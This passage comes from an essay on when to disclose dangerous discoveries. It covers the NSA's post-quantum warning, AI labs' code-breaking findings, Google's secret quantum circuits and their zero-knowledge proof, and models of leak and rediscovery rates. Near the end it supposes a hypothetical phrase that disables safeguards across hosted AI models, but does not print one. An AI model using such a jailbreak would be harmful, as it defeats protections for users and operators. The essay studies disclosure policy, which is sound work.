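This is an inference, and the NSA might have listed much the same methods if it had simply restated its rules. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, pointed out that the guidance does not say that any of the listed methods is broken or weakened, and that the government approves none of them for national security systems anyway. Valsorda also noticed that the agency now allowed operators to combine a new method with an old one, against its previous advice. This change is good evidence that the agency was in a hurry, but it gives little indication of which method is weak.

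The security expert Bruce Schneier read the list the same way the next day. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), he expected a significant weakening, but almost certainly not one that exposes working systems. He later added that a "reliable source" had told him that P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was broken. He noted that cryptographers call a method broken even when it is only weaker than expected. If the source had seen the findings, then the findings had leaked by word of mouth, which supports Valsorda's guess. But Schneier did not know the details, and the source may have been repeating what other cryptographers had inferred.

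Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, did have inside information. "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," he wrote, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). Prince advised organizations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. His advice revealed less than Valsorda's reading because it covered nearly everything that post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace. It was also harder to follow because it left engineers no stopgap, whereas Valsorda would accept RSA as one where nothing newer was available.

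Investors also had to guess. Bitcoin, whose signatures use a 256-bit curve, fell almost 14% on 3 December and then partly recovered, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). By the early hours of 5 December it was below $41,000, about half its level a month earlier. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) adds that the bank Standard Chartered halved its 2027 forecast because Bitcoin's decentralized governance could slow an upgrade. The warning cannot explain the whole fall, because the price had already dropped by roughly a quarter between early November and 2 December. Still, few people doubted the warning, which came from the NSA with the support of eight large companies, and its vagueness let people imagine the worst.

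If Valsorda is right, foreign codebreakers now know which problem to use their computing power on. Otherwise, some defenders are rushing to replace the wrong thing first. Valsorda was already arranging to stop using 256-bit curves for key exchange wherever he had the authority.

### The labs, their critics and the NSA's halt

Anthropic and OpenAI say that they test their models' code-breaking abilities before release because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They are withholding their methods and their exact discovery dates, which might help a rival judge how hard the work was. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. And they have moved the replacement of their own older cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Of everything they announced, this does the most to make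 the warning credible without evidence, because a company would be unlikely to rush such a large job for show.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Christopher Soghoian (2026), an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks the public has been told far too little. He complains that the standards agency NIST has not named an algorithm and that, as he understands it, the experts who know more are sworn to secrecy. Everyone else has to work from "analysis and breadcrumbs". He fears a rushed upgrade like Y2K but without the years of planning and testing, which could cost far more than an orderly one and take down important systems. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government. Soghoian also reports that Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

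Shafi Goldwasser, whom the two companies cite, accepts secrecy about a dangerous result but objects to slowing the research that finds it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls responsible disclosure essential, particularly when defenders need time to assess a discovery and respond. But she argues that cryptography is strong because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field. Many cryptographers without that interest would make the same argument.

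The NSA has reportedly gone further than she would like. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters report that the Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to one of them, and Google's nearly stopped in November. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the labs complied. The agency is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

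OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. VandeHei also approved, calling the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking". *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Soghoian, who did not approve, as saying that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". He added that outsiders never know which side of the NSA is making the decisions, because the agency both protects codes and breaks them.

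A halt on research also removes some of the learning that gives waiting its option value, because labs that stop studying a weakness will not find out how much worse it could become. The delay then only gives defenders time to replace their systems. That may be reason enough for secrecy here, but the secrecy is harder to justify as a way of deciding later with better information.

### Google's withheld circuits

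In March 2026 Google tried to support a warning with proof while keeping the method secret. A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic curve cryptography, but none that large exists, and defenders plan their upgrades partly by how large it would have to be. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gave two new estimates for breaking the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. A machine would need at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine how long the computation takes.

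They calculated that fewer than half a million physical qubits would be enough, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. If a machine of that size did part of the work in advance, it could find a private key about nine minutes after the key's owner revealed the matching public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might have time to redirect a payment.

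The team had previously published such work in full. This time it published the estimates but withheld the circuits, the step-by-step designs of the computation. It reasoned that people who overestimate how difficult an attack would be may put off their defenses, while a detailed design could help attackers. But an estimate without evidence could also do harm. Babbush and Neven (2026) argued in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that an unsubstantiated claim to be able to break a cryptocurrency can itself be an attack on it, because the currency's value depends partly on public confidence.

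Google used a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you hold a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a color-blind friend. Your friend hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If you were guessing, you would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ but doesn't know which one is red.

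Google wrote a public program that runs a circuit on about nine thousand random inputs and checks that its answers are correct and that it stays within stated limits on qubits and gates. Google ran the program on its secret circuits and published a cryptographic proof that they had passed. The program generated the test inputs from the circuit, so Google could not pick easy ones. It tested only the step of the attack that needs the most computing resources, but the resources needed for the rest can be calculated with standard methods. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the proof revealed two general features of their design, but considered neither surprising because recent designs by others shared them.

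Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits forged a proof that it had a better circuit than Google's. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the firm found errors in Google's checking program and fed it a circuit that made it miscount. The forgery passed Google's verification. It appeared to show a circuit that needed fewer qubits than either of Google's and no Toffoli gates, although the circuit actually used about six million of those gates. Google fixed the program, and Babbush and colleagues posted a revised paper on 15 April, with their scientific claims unaffected.

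Until the fix, however, nobody could tell from the proof whether a result was honest or forged, so anyone who believed it was trusting Google. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and other software rather than in scientific experts. The firm could find the errors only because Google had published the program and clear instructions for using it, so Google's openness about the checking partly made up for its secrecy about the circuits.

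Google's secret lasted about two months. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes circuits with about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, published the code because he wanted his result to be fully reproducible, as earlier work had been. He did not address Google's case for secrecy.

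Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement about a year earlier, admits in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that his team had expected the secret to come out within the year. Four months before the proof, the team had published a key technique in a paper on a different quantum algorithm, and Schrottenloher, in Gidney's words, "put two and two together". A group that withholds a finding may therefore also have to withhold the techniques behind it, which may already be published.

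Gidney gives three reasons to expect the same trouble elsewhere. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and in a field as small as quantum computing it might multiply their number a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. And anyone who sees a proof learns whom to threaten for the details. The first reason has some support. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to reduce the resources these circuits need, and Gidney says that Google's paper led directly to such a challenge. By September, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) had reported circuits from the competition that needed fewer resources than the limits Google stated for its low-gate version, but it cautioned that differences in counting and testing rule out a strict comparison.

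Gidney now thinks researchers "should just publish openly". The case only partly supports him. The secrecy achieved little, but its failure also did little harm, because nobody has a quantum computer that can run the circuits and defenders had known the estimates since March. A secret with fewer published components might have lasted longer.

A zero-knowledge proof would also have suited Anthropic and OpenAI less well than it suited Google. It hides how an attack works, but the statement it proves is public, and a useful statement would have had to name the weak algorithm. Google could name its target because it was already well known that quantum computers threaten elliptic curves.

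### Leaks and distrust in the calculation

The lab can add the risk of a leak to its formula. Let μ be the leak rate, the chance per month that the method reaches people who would misuse it while it is still secret. Over the twelve months in which the method matters (T = 12), the secret lasts an average of

M = (1 − e^(−μT)) / μ

months. If the method is harmless, a leak does no damage. If it is harmful, secrecy prevents harm for only M months instead of T. There may also be a fixed cost of delay (c), which does not depend on how long the delay lasts, such as lost trust or the expense of a review. The gain from testing first, compared with publishing now, becomes

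phM − (1 − p)bτ − c

With the lab's numbers, this is 0.6M − 1.6 − c. The table shows the gain in benefit-months. Where the gain is negative, the lab should publish at once.

| Leak rate per month | Chance of a leak within the year | No fixed cost | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.02 | 21% | 4.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 45% | 3.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.10 | 70% | 2.6 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
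| 0.20 | 91% | 1.1 | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| 0.40 | 99% | −0.1 | −1.1 | −3.1 |

A substantial risk of leaks reduces the value of waiting but doesn't eliminate it. With no fixed cost, the lab should still test first even if the method will probably leak within the year, because every month of secrecy prevents some harm. With a fixed cost of 3, the decision is much closer, and a leak rate of 0.10 is enough to favor publishing.

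The risk of a leak also continues after the test. At a leak rate of 0.10, the risk is only 18% during the two-month test, but if the test shows that the method is harmful, the lab has to keep the method secret for another ten months.

An immediate leak to attackers would be worse than publication. The attackers would do all the harm that publishing would have allowed, and everyone else would still wait two months for the benefits, a loss of 1.6 benefit-months. The true loss could be larger, because the lab's harm figure already subtracts the damage that defenders would prevent or repair using the method, and they wouldn't have the method after a leak.

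Reducing distrust can also make leaks more likely. Suppose the lab loses 3 benefit-months because nobody believes it. Twenty outside reviewers could prevent that loss by examining the method and vouching for the lab. But if each reviewer has a 0.5% chance per month of leaking the method, together they raise the monthly leak rate from zero to 0.10, and the lab gains 2.6 benefit-months with or without the reviewers. Five equally careful reviewers, if people trusted them as much as the twenty, would raise the leak rate to only 0.025, and the lab would gain about 4.6 benefit-months.

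Most of the risk of a public warning, by contrast, comes on the day it appears. Suppose the test goes badly, and the lab considers announcing which models are vulnerable. If there is a 20% chance that the announcement reveals the method, the expected harm over the remaining ten months is 0.2 × 30 = 6 benefit-months. The lab should announce only if developers can use the warning to prevent more harm than that, for example by withdrawing the vulnerable models before someone else discovers the variant.

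### Supporting a warning without revealing the method

The holder of a finding can offer several kinds of partial evidence.

| Measure | What outsiders can check | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted reviewers | What the reviewers say about the evidence | Anything a reviewer lets slip |
| Dated commitment | Later, that the holder had the document by a certain date | Very little until the holder opens it |
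| Summary without methods | Only whether the holder acts as if it were true | The target, or how serious the weakness is |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a precise claim is true | The claim itself, and that a solution exists |

Trusted reviewers are persuasive only if they are free to disagree in public. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers published their own assessment the day the papers came out. Prince could say that the December findings were serious but not why, so his readers had to trust him as well as the labs. Reviewers who promised not to describe the method, but could speak freely about the size of the danger, would tell the public more. They might also give away more by accident, since what an expert chooses to emphasize can be as revealing as the NSA's choice of examples.

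A dated commitment lets a lab prove later what a document said on a given date without revealing it now. The lab uses a standard function to compute a short fingerprint of the document, and publishes only the fingerprint. Nobody can work backward from the fingerprint to the document, but once the lab releases the document, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Babbush and colleagues committed to their secret circuits in this way. If the document is short, the lab must add a long random string to it before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise outsiders could compute the fingerprints of likely guesses, such as a sentence naming each common algorithm, and see which one matches.

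The commitment shows when the lab had the document but doesn't show that the document is right. A dishonest lab could commit to several contradictory claims and later open only the one that proved correct. Commitments are most useful for protecting credit, because researchers who can prove later that they were first have less reason to publish quickly. But a commitment gives the people being warned today no additional evidence.

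If a summary leaves out the methods, broad advice such as "replace everything" reveals little but takes a lot of work to follow. Advice to replace one algorithm first takes less work, but it tells attackers which algorithm to target. The NSA's main recommendation, to hurry the move to post-quantum cryptography, was a good compromise because organizations would eventually have had to make that move anyway, and it didn't reveal which of the older methods is weakest. Valsorda drew his conclusions mostly from the more detailed advice about what to look for and which stopgaps to accept. That detail would have been hard to leave out, because operators who cannot upgrade yet need it most. The agency might have sent them the stopgap advice privately, but then more people could have leaked it.

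None of these measures fully replaces publication. Trail of Bits notes that some software defenders rely on the technical details usually published after a fix. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a repair is important without helping anyone design it.

The lab with the audit method can avoid most of these problems during its two-month test. Nobody outside needs to act in that time, so the lab has no reason to announce that it is hiding something. It can deposit a commitment, show the method to a few reviewers and otherwise say nothing. The problems become harder to avoid if the test goes badly and the lab has to tell the developers of vulnerable models.

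## How much does likely rediscovery weaken the case for waiting?

While the lab quietly tests its audit method for two months, it can guard against leaks, but it cannot stop a rival from inventing the same method. Many people think that if others will soon find something anyway, whoever finds it first may as well publish. In April 2026, iTnews reported, Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, wrote that he was tempted to assume that any software flaw found with a language model is "trivially discoverable by others". He saw little point in putting such flaws under embargo, an agreed period of secrecy while developers prepare a fix. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argued that embargoes matter much less than they used to because attackers can now ask their own model to find a flaw and don't need to read about it.

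Likely rediscovery reduces both the harm and the benefit of publishing now, so it cannot by itself turn a bad publication into a good one. If a rival will publish the same method next month, publishing today does little harm and little good, because the world would have had the method a month later anyway.

### The rediscovery condition

The lab can affect only what happens during its lead time, which runs from its publication to the date others would have made the method public anyway. If someone else finds and publishes the method at a constant rate of λ per month (the rediscovery rate), the average wait is 1/λ months. This ignores, for now, that newer methods will replace this one after a year.

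If the lab publishes now, each month of lead time brings an expected benefit of (1 − p)b and an expected harm of ph. Publishing now is therefore worth

[(1 − p)b − ph] / λ

If the lab tests first, it gains something only if the method is harmless and nobody else has published by the end of the test. The chance that nobody has is e^(−λτ). Because the rate is constant, a rival who has not appeared after two months is no closer than at the start, and the expected lead time is still 1/λ. Testing first is worth

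(1 − p)b × e^(−λτ) / λ − c

where c is the fixed cost of delay, such as lost trust. Testing first is better than publishing now if

ph > (1 − p)b × (1 − e^(−λτ)) + λc

The term 1 − e^(−λτ) is the chance that someone else publishes during the test. With no fixed cost, the lab should test first if this chance is below the ratio of expected harm to expected benefit. For the audit method, that ratio is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. The table uses the lab's usual illustrative numbers (p = 0.2, b = 1, h = 3, τ = 2) and gives values in benefit-months.

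| Average time to rediscovery | Chance that someone publishes during the test | Publish now | Test first | Gain from waiting | Gain if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15% | 2.40 | 8.13 | 5.73 | 5.23 |
| 6 months | 28% | 1.20 | 3.44 | 2.24 | 1.74 |
| 3 months | 49% | 0.60 | 1.23 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 2 months | 63% | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.19 | −0.31 |
| 1 month | 86% | 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.59 |

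Publishing and testing have equal value for the lab when the average time to rediscovery is about 1.4 months, or about 2.7 months if waiting itself subtracts a fixed 0.5. If the lab also allows for newer methods replacing this one after a year, the six-month values fall to 1.0 for publishing and 2.8 for testing, but the point where the two options are equal barely changes.

How much rediscovery weakens the case for waiting depends on how long the test takes compared with how long rediscovery takes. With these odds and no fixed cost, the longest test worth running is about 1.4 times the average time to rediscovery. A lab whose rivals would take a month on average to rediscover the finding should still run a one-week test. If the expected harm were a quarter of the expected benefit, the limit would drop to about 0.3 times the average.

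Stanley's and Valsorda's argument is strongest when waiting causes a fixed loss of trust, because everything else in the comparison shrinks with the lead time. When rivals are a month away, publishing and testing differ by only 0.09 benefit-months, less than three days' use of a harmless method, so even a small fixed loss decides between them.

If the expected harm of publishing is at least as large as the expected benefit, the lab should not publish the method without testing it, however close its rivals are to finding it. If rediscovery is imminent, the test may not be worth the effort, but the alternative to testing is to keep the method private and let the rival decide whether to publish.

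The average time until a rival publishes can also mislead when the date is uncertain. Even if the average is short, the rival might take much longer, and a lab that has already published a harmful method is responsible for the harm until then. If the lab knew the exact date, it would break even at 2.7 months, not 1.4.

### The fear of coming second

In McDonald and Siegel's model, the threat of a rival raises the effective interest rate by the rival's rate of arrival. With 2% interest and no rival, the investor should wait until benefits are twice the cost. If a rival will make the opportunity worthless after six months on average, the effective rate becomes 202% a year, and the investor should act once benefits exceed the cost by about 7%.

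An investor who waits loses the project when a rival arrives. When a lab waits and a rival publishes a harmless method first, the public loses nothing, because it then has the method. Rediscovery therefore erodes the value of waiting more slowly for a lab that cares about the public than for a firm competing for a prize.

Most labs also want the credit for publishing first. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed in 1985 how firms adopt a new technology earlier when they fear a rival will adopt it first. Suppose two labs both plan to publish in two months, and the first will get most of the credit. Each would do better by publishing a day before the other, so both keep moving their dates earlier until being first is no better than being second. In 2002, Steven Grenadier studied competition among many firms under uncertainty and found that the option to wait loses most of its value, so firms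 invest even when they expect barely any profit.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies this theory to the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any human cognitive task. In Tan's model, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe caused by either side ruins both. A side that expects its rival to deploy regardless faces the same catastrophe whether or not it holds back, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. It may therefore deploy even when it expects a net loss. Tan acknowledges that the theory can also predict waiting. In work by Helen Weeds, also from 2002, enough uncertainty can lead both rivals to hold back at first and race later.

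Tan's argument applies to a risky finding only if a rival would publish it at about the same time. If the lab is six months ahead on average, withholding a harmful method prevents six months of harm. The reward for publishing first is also smaller, since a lab that is first to publish an audit method gains only credit and perhaps customers.

The desire for credit can still distort the decision. A lab that publishes now is certain to be first. If it tests the method before publishing, and rivals are six months away on average, there is only a 57% chance that the method passes and the lab is still first. A lab that valued being first at more than about 5.2 benefit-months would publish at once, even though the public would be 2.2 benefit-months better off if it waited. The theory of preemption therefore gives reason to expect that labs will publish too early, but it doesn't show that they should.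 A dated commitment would remove some of the pressure.

The rediscovery rate also depends on what rivals decide, since a rival who has the method may be withholding it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a similar problem in which two firms develop a technology that may cause a disaster. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would prefer to stop if the other stops. If each sees immediately when the other has stopped, neither continues past a certain point. If they find out slowly enough, both may continue until the disaster happens, and if they trust each other too little, they always do.

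Their model concerns building a technology, but labs that withhold findings resemble the firms in it that get news slowly. A lab can see a rival's paper but not a rival's decision to withhold one. A lab that publishes because it assumes nobody else is withholding may end a restraint that was working.

### How long rediscovery used to take

Most of the data on rediscovery comes from software flaws. In 2017 the think tank RAND studied more than 200 flaws that private parties had found and that were unknown to the software's makers. Defense Daily's *RAND study finds zero day software vulnerabilities lifespan almost seven years* reported an average of 6.9 years from private discovery to public disclosure. CyberScoop reported that other people found about 5.7% of a stockpile of such flaws within a year and 40% within 14 years. At a constant 5.7% a year, the average time to rediscovery would be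 about 17 years, and there would be almost no risk of rediscovery during a two-month test.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more rediscovery when it searched software makers' records for duplicate reports. Independent parties had reported the same flaw in 12.7% of more than 2,600 cases. The rate ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android operating system, and for both products more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for about two years.

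RAND studied flaws whose holders had kept them private, while Herr and colleagues counted reports to companies, which mostly stop once a company has fixed the flaw. Together, the two studies suggest that the rediscovery rate varies greatly between flaws. Most went years without being found again, but a minority were found again almost immediately.

Inventions in cryptography have also stayed secret for years before others rediscovered them. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in a classified report that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks devised a practical method in 1973. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented essentially the same method in the United States in 1977, and it became known as RSA. Another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a way to agree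 on a key over an open line in 1974, two years before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea. GCHQ did not reveal until 1997 that its staff had been first.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for longer. It attacks a cipher by tracking how small differences between inputs affect the outputs. IBM's researchers knew of it by 1974 and strengthened the cipher they were designing, which became the US Data Encryption Standard. They kept the technique secret at the National Security Agency's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it about 16 years later.

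These gaps, from 2 to 16 years, come from a time when very few people outside governments worked on cryptography. They are also a selective sample, because historians can measure a gap only if someone eventually rediscovers the secret and its first holder admits having had it.

AI companies have had much shorter leads. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but withheld the details and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable model with comparable results on mathematics and programming, along with a paper explaining how reinforcement learning had taught it to reason.

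Only four months separated the two releases, although OpenAI must have had its method for some time before the first. Outsiders cannot check how similar the methods are. OpenAI had also shown its rivals that the approach worked and roughly what kind of training to try, so the rediscovery was not fully independent. If rivals took four months on average to reproduce the audit method, a two-month test would still gain the lab 1.1 benefit-months.

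### AI speeds up the search

AI has made rediscovery much faster for at least some software flaws. Willy Tarreau, a developer who handles reports to the Linux kernel's security list, wrote that in 2026 the list was receiving five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, up from two or three a week about two years earlier (quoted in Willison 2026). The list also received duplicate reports every day from people using similar tools, which Tarreau wrote had "never happened before".

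According to iTnews, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, sees different groups report the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. If the average time to rediscovery were three days, a lab with the audit method's odds could justify a test of up to about four days. The Linux project requires people to treat AI-found bugs as public, but the kernel documentation also tells them not to post a reproducer, the material that lets others trigger the bug, which makes the rule less drastic.

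People also find the same flaws without AI. On 30 April 2026 Hyunwoo Kim privately reported Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The embargo was due to last until 12 May, but someone else published an exploit on 7 May, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug*. Trevor, a developer, told iTnews that the breach was accidental. Trevor had spotted the weakness in a public code change, without using AI, and had not known of the embargo.

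A hint that a flaw exists can be enough for an AI agent to find it. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, whose agents found an exploit before the public patch was available, although he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. If the lab announces that it is withholding something, it can therefore help rivals find it sooner. If rivals would take six months on average to find the audit method by themselves, but only one month after an announcement, an immediate announcement would shorten the expected delay by five months.

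- If the lab tests quietly, the expected value is 3.4 benefit-months.
- If it publishes at once, the expected value is 1.2.
- If it announces that the method exists and then tests it, the expected value is 1.1. A harmless method reaches the public slightly sooner, but a harmful one arrives five months early, at an expected cost of 3.0.

Under these assumptions, announcing the method and withholding the details is slightly worse than publishing everything.

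The broadest evidence comes from *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research written partly by authors from the US standards agency NIST. Organizations published 89,749 new CVE records for software flaws from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Among records that named a finder, the number of different finders rose from 3,987 to 10,326. Finders who had never been credited before received 70% of the credits. More people with capable tools are looking for flaws, which should raise the rediscovery rate.

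However, attackers do not yet seem to be using this to overtake defenders. Among flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their publication, the median flaw was listed two to five days after publication in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, 24% to 30% of these flaws were listed by the day their record appeared, with no trend. If attackers were rediscovering many more embargoed flaws, that share should have risen. Lbath and colleagues caution that attackers may be using AI in ways that such catalogs miss.

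### How much different models find in common

Experiments show less overlap than the Linux developers' experience would suggest. The security company Echo had three models search three open-source projects with the same instructions and validation process. The models reported 121 distinct potential issues. Only one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and each of the other 100 was found by just one model (Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*).

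The three models made 143 discoveries between them, and 43 of these were of issues that at least one other model also found. When a model found an issue, the chance that at least one of the other two had also found it was therefore 30%. This chance is higher than 17%, even though 83% of the issues were found by just one model, because an issue found by several models counts as several discoveries.

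There was about a 16% chance that one particular other model had found the same issue. If ten other searches each had an independent 16% chance of finding it, there would be an 83% chance that at least one did. The true figure would be lower, because some flaws are easier to find than others and different searches tend to find the same easy ones. Still, even if any two searches overlap only a little, thousands of people searching could produce duplicates every day.

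Other tests show that some flaws are much harder for AI models to find than others. In *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), the security company AISLE gave ten inexpensive models the files containing 95 flaws that its own AI system had discovered. The best model found 65 of them in four attempts. When the models also received a short briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws, and none found 11 of the others. Nearly all of the 21 were in JavaScript or PHP, languages common in web applications, while nine of the 11 were in C, which programmers use for much basic infrastructure.

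In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested whether three other models could rediscover six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. The models received the right files, but only six of their 54 attempts succeeded. The strongest, GPT-5.5, found one flaw in all three attempts and another in two of three, but found none of the other four.

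The models in both experiments were told where to look, which made rediscovery easier than it would be in practice. But David and Gervais gave each model only three attempts per flaw, whereas a well-funded attacker could make thousands. Neither experiment measured how many months pass before someone finds a flaw. The results do suggest that a holder should not apply one average to every AI-assisted finding, because several parties may find an easy flaw on the day a new model comes out, while a hard one may go unfound for a long time.

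There is less evidence about the rediscovery of inventions such as the audit method, which no one can find just by searching existing code. Schrottenloher matched Google's secret quantum circuits within about two months, and Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. These cases show that a discoverer's lead can be short, but people notice simultaneous discoveries more readily than findings nobody else has made.

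### Rediscovery in secret

The formula so far assumes that anyone who finds the method publishes it. A rival may instead use it secretly, and the lab would see no sign. In October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended.

Intelligence agencies can also discover software flaws that other agencies are keeping secret. Some of the evidence comes from stolen National Security Agency hacking tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked. Herr and colleagues note that one of five serious flaws in the leak had already turned up in someone else's attacks. They warn against treating this as a 20% rediscovery rate, because nobody outside the agency knows how many flaws it had collected.

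Secret rediscovery has the same effect as a leak to attackers. If it happens at a rate of μ a month, withholding a harmful method prevents harm only until someone either publishes it or begins to misuse it. The gain from testing first becomes

ph / (λ + μ) − (1 − p)b × (1 − e^(−λτ)) / λ − c

Suppose others would publish the method after six months on average. With no secret finders and no fixed cost, testing first gains 2.2 benefit-months. If attackers would also find it secretly after six months on average, the gain falls to 0.4. If those extra finders published the method instead, so that public rediscovery took three months on average, the gain would be 0.6. Secret rediscovery weakens the case for waiting more because it removes some of the protection from waiting without bringing the public any benefit sooner.

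This calculation assumes that one secret attacker does as much harm as full publication, which is usually too pessimistic. Attackers who use AI also have to sort real findings from false ones. Echo's three models produced 446 reports before the company removed duplicates and errors, and Valsorda thinks attackers probably face the same bottleneck as defenders. But if a single capable group could do most of the damage, the lab should treat that group's likely progress as a leak rate, even if nobody has published.

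### When rivals use the same tools

Labs train similar models on similar data and apply them to similar problems, so their discoveries are likely to come close together in time. Dahlman pointed out to the Linux developers that one user's work with a model is unlikely to reveal an embargoed flaw to another user, because embargoes last at most 14 days and training a new model takes much longer. Two users with similar tools can still find the same flaw independently.

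A lab can therefore learn something about its lead from how it made the discovery. If the audit method took a few hours' work with a public model, others can do the same today, but if it needed an unreleased model, rivals may have to wait for a comparable one. Lbath and colleagues estimate that downloadable models match closed ones on security benchmarks after about eight months. The downloadable GLM 5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners, and in Anthropic's tests it built complete exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

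Suppose no rival can find the method for the first four months, and after that a rival takes a month on average to find it. Publishing now is worth 1.0 benefit-months and testing first is worth 2.4, because the lab can finish the whole test before any rival can find the method. The lab can rely on those four months only if its closest rivals have no unreleased models of their own, but Anthropic and OpenAI both had such models.

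With a public tool, the lab may not know how easy its method is to rediscover. Suppose it thinks rivals are equally likely to take an average of 1 month or 11 months. Testing first then gains 2.5 benefit-months, slightly more than the 2.2 it would gain if the lab knew the average was 6 months. Testing gains 5.1 if the average is 11 months and loses only 0.09 if it is 1 month, because the choice then makes little difference. Uncertainty about rivals is therefore a poor reason to publish at once, unless even a short delay would cause a large loss or the most likely rivals are attackers who would keep the method to themselves.

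## When is a short delay worthwhile even if others will soon find the same thing?

The lab learns what it has found from the two-month test of the audit method, but the test does not make the world safer. With other findings, defenders can use the delay to protect themselves, so waiting can be right even when a rival is close to finding the same thing.

Suppose the same lab discovers a phrase that switches off the safeguards of AI models hosted by several companies. The companies need three months on average to fix this. If the phrase becomes public before they finish, attackers will do damage worth 12 benefit-months in the meantime (L = 12). Publication would also help auditors look for similar weaknesses elsewhere, so each month of delay loses one benefit-month (b = 1). The lab already knows that the phrase works and has nothing left to test. It can tell the companies privately and wait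 for the fix.

### A race between the fix and a rival

Let μ be the rate per month at which the companies finish their defense, so they take 1/μ months on average. (This μ is not the leak rate.) Rivals find and publish the phrase at the rediscovery rate λ. The lab stops waiting when either happens, so it waits 1/(λ + μ) months on average, and the chance that the companies finish the defense first is μ/(λ + μ).

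Compared with publishing now, waiting therefore saves Lμ/(λ + μ) and forgoes b/(λ + μ). If there is also a fixed cost of delay c, the gain from waiting is

(Lμ − b) / (λ + μ) − c

and waiting is better if

Lμ > b + c(λ + μ)

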